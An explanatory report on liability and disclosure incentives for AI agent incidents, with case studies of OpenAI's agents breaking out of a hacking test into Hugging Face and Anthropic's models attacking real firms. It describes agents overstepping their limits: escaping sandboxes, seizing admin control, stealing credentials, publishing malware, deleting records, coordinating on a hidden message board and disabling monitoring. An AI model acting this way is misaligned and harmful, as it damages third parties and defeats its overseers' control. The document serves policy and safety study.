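# Legal liability and the disclosure of AI agent misbehaviour

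## Agent incidents, liability and the decision to disclose

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or submitting web forms, rather than only producing text. Because an agent chooses many of its own steps, it can do things nobody asked for, sometimes on computers that belong to third parties. In 2026, several developers (the companies that train the models) disclosed such incidents. The best known happened in July 2026, when agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

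Often only the developer can explain such an event, because it holds the logs of the agent's instructions and each command it ran. The affected organisation may see odd traffic or nothing at all. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients, reports that two of the three had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). But the records that explain an incident can also support a lawsuit over it. Liability, meaning legal responsibility that can lead to damages, fines or criminal penalties, therefore affects whether a developer looks for incidents, whom it tells and how much it explains. Data breach laws, which require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked, deal with a similar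 problem and are an obvious possible template.

### What counts as an incident

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, distinguishes agents from other AI systems mainly by how many steps they take. An ordinary system can fail on a single input and output. An agent pursues a goal through a long run of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, so an account of what went wrong has to cover the whole run.

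An agent incident is an event in which an agent took significant actions that its operator had not instructed or had ruled out, whether or not harm followed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not lead to one, such as when somebody left a test environment connected to the internet but no agent used the connection.

It is not always obvious whose instructions count when judging whether an agent misbehaved. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, defines an agent's deviance as departure from a rule held by a specified audience, which may be the user, the developer or a third party. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives an example from Australia, where a user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped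 somebody else. The user got what he wanted, but the gym and the person who lost the place would describe the event quite differently.

Definitions of an incident also differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They find that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only events that caused harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly did. The narrower definitions exclude a case where an agent explored a stranger's server without damaging anything, which is the sort of event a developer would most want to study.

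### Three audiences and three clocks

A developer that finds an incident can notify the people or organisations affected, report it to a public authority or a shared reporting body, or publish it for everyone else. An affected company needs to know immediately which of its machines and passwords may be at risk. An authority can use information about causes and patterns, perhaps provided in confidence. Outside researchers want enough detail to learn from the failure, but publishing that detail also makes it available to every potential plaintiff.

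The time between an incident and its publication has three parts: from the event to its detection, from detection to notification, and from notification to publication. Lawyers tend to worry about the last two, because legal deadlines commonly start when an organisation learns of an event. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) warns that several deadlines can run at once. These deadlines do little to shorten the time before detection, and automated monitoring does not eliminate that delay. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the victim told the developer rather than the other way round.

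### Routes to liability

A company harmed by an AI agent will probably consider a negligence claim first. It must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without fault). Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Earlier incidents make this easier, because a developer that knows its agents have left a test environment before will struggle to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

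Product liability focuses on a defect in the product rather than the maker's conduct. Courts have been extending it to software. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand further suits waiting on the outcome. In the EU, a new directive makes claims over defective commercial software easier from December 2026, but it compensates only natural persons. A company whose servers an agent entered would need another legal basis for its claim.

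Computer-misuse law seems the natural fit, but its intent requirements make it difficult to apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue. One clause covers a person who intentionally gains such access and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that a company might meet this test by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside world. They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, upheld in 1991, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him.

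The argument has a gap, because recklessness in that clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris released a program he had built to enter other people's machines, whereas a developer that tried to contain its agents but did so badly intended nearly the opposite. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. British law raises the same problem, since the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in that law where a harmful system is released negligently or recklessly.

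On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's equivalent statute, alleging that the company "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the claim also relies on a provision, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That provision does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is presumably why the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI already knew its agents were running amok, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports.

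A federal appeals court narrowed both the federal and the Californian statute in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the ruling: when a customer sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon's site, the customer is the one who "accessed" the site. This helps developers whose agents follow a customer's orders, but it may help much less with incidents during a developer's own tests, where no customer gave an order.

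Contracts govern claims by customers and testing partners and can limit what a developer owes them, but a stranger whose server an agent entered has no such contract with the developer. Even with customers, the protection is uncertain. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that agents acting for users could lead to large and unpredictable claims, and that it was unclear how far contract terms would hold.

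Public authorities can sue without having suffered any loss. California did so on 16 November 2026, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading users and the public about its testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of gains and $2,500 for each violation. The second accusation concerns OpenAI's statements, so a developer can be separately liable for how it describes its own safety practice.

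Securities law similarly penalises materially misleading statements to investors. This became pressing for Anthropic when it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, including the risk that AI systems act harmfully without human intervention. A warning that something might happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened.

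### Why a candid report is also evidence

In a US lawsuit, each side can obtain the other's relevant documents through a process called discovery, and a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. A good incident report gives the date when staff first noticed the problem, the safeguard that failed and any earlier occurrence of the same fault. These are close to the facts that a negligence claimant has to prove. California's complaint, for example, cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents in testing, a figure that the state says came from OpenAI.

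Privilege is the main protection against discovery. It covers certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, but not the underlying facts, and a company that publishes its findings gives up the protection for what it publishes. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks the fear of discovery explains much of the industry's silence. The federation of corporate contributors that he hoped for in 2018 never formed. He advises companies to collect incident data internally and have in-house counsel turn it into engineering requirements without adding to liability. This would help a firm learn from its own incidents, but it does little for anyone outside. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, says that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites experience in cyber insurance, where lawyers already run many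 breach investigations under privilege.

Records can help a defendant too. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and who approved it, because a documented analysis can counter a charge of recklessness. A company that took all of this advice would have detailed records of what it decided before a test but little on what went wrong afterwards.

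Disclosure also exposes a company to demands it would not face if it stayed silent. After OpenAI acknowledged the July intrusion, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and to stop the tests that had led to the hacking (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

### What pulls the other way

Not disclosing an incident carries its own legal risks. A manufacturer that learns of a danger in its product may owe users a warning, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) notes that failure to disclose has been an issue in litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. Some statutes also punish concealment separately from the underlying harm. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives two examples from US law. A company that fails to report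 a release of hazardous substances faces fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release, and a driver who leaves the scene of an accident commits a crime even if causing the accident was not a crime.

Damages can also grow while the developer waits to disclose. If an agent has copied a company's access keys, the keys keep working until someone tells the company to change them. A developer that withheld an early warning is easy to blame for the losses it would have prevented, and a jury that learns of a cover-up may add punitive damages.

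### The disclosure inequality

A small model shows how these forces compare. Let D be what disclosure costs the developer in legal fees, settlements, fines and lost business. Let q be the chance that the incident surfaces anyway, and P the penalty for having concealed it. Silence then has an expected cost of q(D + P), and a developer that cares only about money discloses if

D < q(D + P), or equivalently P > D(1 − q)/q.

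Suppose D is $20 million. If the incident has an even chance of surfacing, a concealment penalty above $20 million is enough to make disclosure the cheaper choice. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $180 million, nine times the cost of disclosure. A penalty of $1 million is enough only when q is above about 95%. Legislators could instead lower the cost of disclosure through a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes a legal consequence for those who meet its conditions, in this case by reporting the incident. With q at one in ten and P at $1 million, the safe harbour would have to bring the cost of disclosure below $2.1 million.

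Extra damages from continuing harm enter the sum in the same place as P, and the developer discounts them by the same q. That weakens the case for relying on ordinary tort law. If victims cannot detect an intrusion or trace it to a developer, the prospect of larger damages later gives the developer little reason to disclose now, however large those damages would be. The developer discounts P further when enforcement is weak. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models reporting duties for AI vendors. It multiplies the exposure to enforcement by the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form, so a duty with narrow scope or poor follow-up adds little.

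The inequality leaves out reputation, staff, conscience and repeated dealings. Reputation can favour either disclosure or concealment, since customers may punish the incident or the cover-up. Staff mostly raise q, because every employee who has read the logs is a possible whistleblower, and the Iowa-led coalition asked OpenAI to protect such people from retaliation. A developer also has to deal with the same regulators and testing partners again, and if they discover one hidden incident, they will doubt every earlier assurance.

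These omissions matter. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that two of the affected organisations had missed, where q was presumably low and the inequality alone would have predicted silence. Perhaps D was also low, because OpenAI had disclosed first and Anthropic could attribute the events to a misconfigured test. Or Anthropic may simply have thought it should tell them. The model is better at showing how large a penalty has to be when no other factors apply than at forecasting what any one developer will do.

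### Paying people to confess

Kaplow and Shavell derived the same condition thirty years earlier from the enforcer's side. In their model, a person who commits a harmful act can report it and pay a sanction r, or keep quiet and face a probability p of an examination that leads to a larger sanction s. People report if r is no more than ps. The authority does best by setting r equal to ps, which in the example above is 10% of $21 million, or $2.1 million.

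Their result answers the common worry that leniency lets wrongdoers off. Someone deciding whether to act expects to pay ps with or without the reporting scheme, so deterrence stays the same. The authority saves the cost of examining those who confess, and risk-averse people can exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. Because the chance of detection is low, a developer that stays silent about a $20 million harm already expects to pay only $2.1 million on average, so a safe harbour set at that amount doesn't weaken deterrence further.

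Several of the model's assumptions fit agent incidents badly. The model has one authority setting both sanctions, but a developer's D is the sum of claims by victims, shareholders, customers and regulators in several countries, and no single body can discount the total. The model also treats sanctions only as a means of deterrence, whereas much of D in a real case is compensation. Cutting D to a tenth would leave the victim to bear the rest of the loss, unless a fund or an insurer pays.

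The chance of detection varies as well. Kaplow and Shavell concede that a discount set for the average case may not persuade people who know they are unlikely to be caught to come forward. They suggest a large discount for someone who confesses while the authorities have little evidence, and a small one later. Applied to agent incidents, this would favour a developer that informs a victim who has noticed nothing over one that admits the attack after the victim has published an account of it.

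The model also treats the wrongdoer as one person, but a company is made up of many. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, point out that schemes that encourage companies to report often protect their employees too, while schemes that reward employees for reporting are rare and do not systematically address the company's own penalty. An engineer who finds a transcript of an agent misbehaving may fear for their job, even if the general counsel would gain from a prompt report.

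Above all, a person can confess only to what he knows. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. Agent incidents often go unnoticed too, because the transcript of a break-in may go unread among a very large number of ordinary ones.

### Whether to look at all

The inequality applies once the developer knows of an incident, but the developer first chooses whether to search for one. If the penalty P applies only to knowing concealment, a developer that never looks faces an expected cost of qD, since it still pays D if a victim traces the incident to it. In the running example, D is $20 million and q is one in ten, so this cost is $2 million. The table compares the options for a single incident at these values.

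| Rule | Find it and disclose | Find it and stay silent | Never look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment penalty of $1 million | $20 million | $2.1 million | $2 million |
| Concealment penalty of $200 million | $20 million | $22 million | $2 million |
| Penalty of $1 million, with a safe harbour that cuts the cost of disclosing to $2 million | $2 million | $2.1 million | $2 million |

The large penalty is effective when the developer already knows about the incident. But it also discourages searching, because finding the incident now costs $18 million more than missing it. A search pays only if repairing the fault is worth at least that much. A safe harbour at or below qD removes this extra cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar rule, with reduced penalties for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The law could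 also penalise the failure to look, either through a duty to monitor or through the doctrine in US criminal law that treats deliberate blindness as knowledge.

Polinsky and Shavell work out the same tension for product risks. A firm sells a product whose expected harm, h, it does not know, and it can pay to find out. Write π(h) for its profit when buyers know the harm to be h. Under a duty to disclose, learning h is worth

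E[π(h)] − π(E[h]),

the average profit with the risk known, less the profit when buyers assume the average risk. Without the duty the firm publishes only results better than the harm that buyers infer from silence, E[h|N]. The value of learning h is then the expected gain π(h) − π(E[h|N]), counted over those good results alone.

In an example from their appendix, nine buyers in ten value the product at 5 and one in ten at 7, production is free, and the harm is 4 with probability 0.8 or 6 with probability 0.2. With a duty to disclose, a firm that has not looked into the harm charges 0.6 and sells to everyone. A firm that has looked earns 1 per buyer after good news and 0.1 after bad, or 0.82 on average, so looking is worth 0.22. Without the duty, if about 42% of firms have looked, buyers expect a harm of 4.6 from a silent firm, which then earns 0.4 per buyer. A firm that looks earns 1 after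 good news and stays silent after bad, earning 0.4. Its average is 0.88, so looking is worth 0.48, more than twice as much as with the duty.

A firm can hide bad information by staying silent because buyers cannot tell whether it knows something bad or never checked. An AI developer can hide incidents in the same way by not publishing them.

Firms search more for risks when they have no duty to disclose what they find, but the findings are put to better use when they do. Either regime can therefore leave society better off, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which one does. The same conclusion holds under negligence, because firms in the model take proper care and so never pay damages. Under strict liability, a duty to disclose makes no difference, because buyers know they will be compensated for any harm and so the risk no longer affects what they buy.

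The model's core mechanism carries over to agents, since a duty to reveal bad news lowers the value of looking for it. The welfare result carries over less well. In the model, all the social benefit of voluntary disclosure comes from extra good news reaching buyers, but incident reporting is meant to reveal bad news, which voluntary disclosure suppresses. The model may also understate the benefit of voluntary disclosure, because it holds h fixed, while a real developer that learns of a fault in private can still repair it.

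The results on liability depend on the model's assumption that the harm falls on buyers, who are always compensated under strict liability. An agent's victims are often strangers to the developer, and a stranger who has not noticed an intrusion cannot sue over it under any liability rule. Such victims can be compensated only if the developer discloses the intrusion, so the finding that a duty to disclose makes no difference no longer holds.

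The negligence result depends on the assumptions that courts set the right standard of care and that firms choose their care before they learn anything. Neither assumption holds for agents, because the standard is unsettled, as Calo observes, and knowledge of one incident raises the care that a court will expect before the next test. Real negligence law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid looking for misbehaviour, and the model leaves this reason out.

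A duty to disclose also works only if an authority can find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least some of the time, through subpoenas and testimony under oath. When California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to the state's complaint. If an authority cannot get more than this, mandatory disclosure starts to work like voluntary disclosure.

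Polinsky and Shavell add that the conflict would disappear if governments could perfectly regulate the search, because firms could then no longer choose to stay ignorant. Existing rules regulate it only partially. For example, US regulations require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. A comparable rule for agents would have to specify which transcripts a developer must search and what to look for, but developers are still learning what an incident looks like in their own logs.

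## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material that would help them pass. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI's staff had seen the first warning signs about six weeks earlier, but the company traced the break-in to its own models only after Hugging Face had announced it.

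Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Hugging Face investigated the attack, but OpenAI's own account is almost the only source for what happened inside the company before the alert of 19 July.

### From the first signs to the first post

According to OpenAI, agents in research experiments had found an unintended way onto the internet by 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this unauthorised access. It also saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software service that had become a kind of message board.

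On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July the overloaded service failed, and the next day responders opened a security incident. They found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weakness closed. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams have long had routines for reporting flaws to vendors. It seems to have been much less clear in July who decided when to notify outsiders about misbehaviour by agents, since OpenAI's August reforms include settling that question.

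The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet by another route. Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI places the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 9 July the agents were inside a third party's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

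Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, described the model behind the attack as "still not known". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, as a worried customer that wanted to know whether the attacker had reached its data.

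On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to suspicious activity in their own research network that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

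OpenAI states in the technical report that it told Hugging Face about the link the same day, 20 July. A less precise sentence in its accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), can be read as dating both the notification and the public announcement to 21 July. The technical report is more detailed, and the difference is at most a day.

### The three clocks

The table measures the three stages of disclosure for the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems, using OpenAI's dates.

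| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 11 July, first confirmed access | 19 July, internal alert | 8 days |
| Detection to notification | 19 July | 20 July, OpenAI informs Hugging Face | 1 day |
| Notification to publication | 20 July | 21 July, OpenAI's first post | 1 day |

The first stage lasted ten days if it is counted from 9 July, as Hugging Face does. With either start date, nearly all the delay came before detection, so a legal deadline that started when OpenAI learned of the intrusion would have changed very little.

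The delay in disclosure is longer if measured from the late-May signs. An internal team spotted the unauthorised internet access almost at once, but eight weeks passed before OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had broken in. This measure is a little unfair to OpenAI, since for most of that time there was no break-in to report. But it has some basis, because OpenAI disclosed in August that agents had already used Hugging Face users' accounts without permission on 13 and 26 May. The company found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July attack, but its report describing that activity came three months later.

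OpenAI added two updates to its July post. In the first, dated 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It did not name the services but promised to keep notifying their owners directly. The second update, a day later, named the outside reviewers: the security company CrowdStrike and two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research.

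Some incidents took even longer to emerge. A May attack on RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language, and intrusions into Australian government websites came to light only after July. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both now feature in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Why the early signs did not reach the responders

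OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Much of the activity in May had occurred in training runs, whereas the July incident arose in a cybersecurity test and first appeared as a failed server. Responders treated it as a server problem and rebuilt the server. This also cleared the message board, though OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage.

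This explanation is incomplete. The responders who investigated the alert of 27 June had already seen the message board and connected it to the hacking test. So by 5 July some of OpenAI's incident staff knew about the board, but their leaders had not heard about it, either from them or from another team.

This may have been easier to miss because the test involved hacking. Staff expect such a test to produce hacking, so an alert about suspicious activity can look like the test working as designed. OpenAI writes more broadly that agent misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An alignment researcher might have worried that agents were cooperating without permission, while a security engineer would have looked first for the flaw the agents had used.

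OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue even though the alert was real.

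### Failure to recognise, or a decision to withhold

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is hiding an incident or has not recognised it. The disclosure inequality applies only if the company knows what it has found, so what this case can show about liability depends on which is true.

The evidence suggests that, up to 19 July, OpenAI had not recognised that its agents were behind the intrusion. It restarted the tests on 7 July and kept running them throughout the intrusion and for three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It would have had good reason to stop them if it had known its agents were inside another company's network. Its enquiry of 17 July, made as a customer, would also have been strange if it already knew the answer. Forlini cites a Reuters report that also indicates OpenAI realised this after 16 July.

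Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The May and June signs show that some employees knew agents could get out, but not that anyone knew agents had entered Hugging Face in July. Wilful blindness is harder to rule out, since OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off these tests, but the company may have given priority to other uses. It says that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding work.

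There is more reason to ask whether OpenAI withheld information after 20 July than before. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Neither that post nor the two July updates mentioned the signs in May and June or the security incident of 5 July, which involved the same software and which OpenAI had handled only two weeks earlier. Anyone bringing a negligence claim would want to know about both.

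OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving out the earlier events. It described its findings as preliminary, and investigators may not yet have worked out how those events fitted in. The company published them in August, when doing so plainly carried legal risk. But for five weeks, someone reading the post would not have known that the agents had misbehaved before.

### Calls for more detail

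The first post left out much else. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that OpenAI had not said what data its agents had reached or how long they had access, and that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems.

Within days, several prominent figures in the field asked OpenAI for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports these requests and OpenAI's replies in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. A spokesperson promised a technical report once the review was complete but gave no date, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's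 president, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

On 25 July Delangue called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details for others to study. On 27 July Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction of the intrusion, to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI published an update of seven bullet points on 28 July.

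The August report answered many of the questions by giving the date on which OpenAI made the connection, distinguishing the roles of the two models and setting out the earlier warnings. OpenAI's summary quoted only short excerpts of the agents' reasoning and messages, so Schulman did not get the transcript he wanted from it. Redwood, whose chief scientist had been among the critics, investigated the models' behaviour with METR, and they published their findings on the same day.

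Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because corrections are normal in an investigation, and the July accounts needed some. OpenAI first called its unnamed model "pre-release", then explained a week later that it had never intended to release it. Hugging Face had to amend its reconstruction to clarify that the agents had exploited a customer's application at Modal and had not compromised Modal itself. Such corrections also give a company that expects lawsuits a reason to publish late, because an opposing lawyer can present an early mistake as an attempt to mislead.

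### Legal action since the intrusion

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", and The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini.

Delangue's statement probably helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because prosecutors, not victims, decide whether to bring charges, and hacking statutes generally do not require malice. OpenAI's best defence is still that it did not know or intend that its agents would enter Hugging Face's systems. The statement's friendly tone may do more to reduce the chance of a private claim.

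Hugging Face has so far pressed its case mainly outside court. Delangue asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions. This access had some practical value because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked part of Hugging Face's forensic work.

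In August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, Mack (2026) reports in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. On 24 August Alabama, one of the fifteen states, issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents. The state is investigating possible violations of its consumer protection laws, including its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Priest (2026) in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, disclosed his own subpoena at the start of October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

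The agents had not attacked the nonprofit that sued OpenAI on 29 September. The nonprofit claims standing on the ground that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Constantin reports that the suit seeks no damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. The nonprofit wants a court order barring OpenAI, and the agents it builds, from accessing computers without authorisation. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Even without damages, such an order could force a company that cannot guarantee containment to stop some tests.

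In California's suit of 16 November, Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes two of them: an October disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and a research report a month later on how supervision gets harder as models improve. Bonta also alleges that nobody can know the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent.

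OpenAI also relies on its publications. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited the detailed technical and independent reports as proof of a transparent effort to deal with the problem, and complained that the state was singling out one company for a challenge every major lab had identified. Disclosure gave the state material for its complaint, but it also gave OpenAI its main answer to the charge of secrecy, so a developer watching this case could see a reason to disclose or a reason not to.

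### Did the prospect of liability affect what OpenAI disclosed?

OpenAI disclosed the incident despite the risk of liability, but by 21 July silence had become a poor option. Hugging Face had announced the attack, called in law enforcement and found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. In the disclosure inequality, q, the chance that the incident would surface anyway, was close to one. If disclosure costs $20 million and the chance of exposure is 99%, an extra penalty of about $200,000 for concealment is enough to make disclosure cheaper.

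Disclosure may also have been less damaging than usual, because OpenAI announced the incident jointly with Hugging Face, under a headline about partnership and with a warm quotation from Delangue. Even if no law required it to report the incident, a company in this position would have had good reason to do so.

OpenAI says it wanted to help defenders understand what AI models can now do. The speed of the first post fits that explanation, but it also fits the calculation above, because either motive would have led OpenAI to publish on about 21 July. The evidence from July does not show which motive it had. It is also unknown whether OpenAI would have told the public if Hugging Face had kept quiet. OpenAI would probably have discovered the intrusion anyway, because the alert of 19 July came from its own network and its own search found the stolen credentials.

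The security researcher Marcus Hutchins suspected a third motive, publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he called OpenAI's post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The post gives his view some support, since it described the attack as involving state-of-the-art capabilities, included a chart comparing models' hacking skills and invited defenders to apply for access. But publicity explains the August report much less well, because a company seeking only to advertise its models would be unlikely to disclose that staff had seen warning signs in May and let a test continue after an alert in June.

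The August report is better evidence of candour, because few people outside OpenAI could have known the facts in it. OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only "could have". The stronger wording comes close to conceding a lapse in care. But OpenAI was under pressure to disclose this time too, because Alabama had demanded the relevant documents two days earlier, and METR and Redwood were about to publish their own findings.

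A smaller disclosure is perhaps more telling. OpenAI added four accounts to the list on 28 July. In two of them, its agents had only read data, and those two played no part in compromising Hugging Face. Hiding them would have been less risky for OpenAI than hiding the attack. OpenAI disclosed them anyway, though without naming the services, and doing so probably did it little harm.

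## Incidents that Anthropic found by searching its own records

Hugging Face noticed that somebody was attacking it, so the July intrusion was going to become public in some form. Anthropic's intrusions, which at least two of the victims had missed, might never have surfaced, because the evidence lay in test transcripts that Anthropic had not examined closely. Underreporting, the gap between the incidents that occur and those that companies report, can therefore arise because a developer does not know that it has anything to report, as well as from a decision to stay silent.

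### The July search

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face. It checked whether Claude had reached real systems in any of 141,006 test runs where the model could have obtained internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff halted all hacking tests on the first day of the review, identified three incidents on the second, and on 27 July notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments. Anthropic published the report on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of the three organisations.

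Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

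Anthropic also listed what it and Irregular could have done to prevent the intrusions or make them less likely: check every route to the internet before testing, monitor the logs in real time and read transcripts more thoroughly. A negligence claimant would find that list useful, and Anthropic published it six days after finding the incidents. Anthropic was less critical of its models, and in September it withdrew its initial view that the failure had been mainly operational. The harm also looked worse in September, when Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

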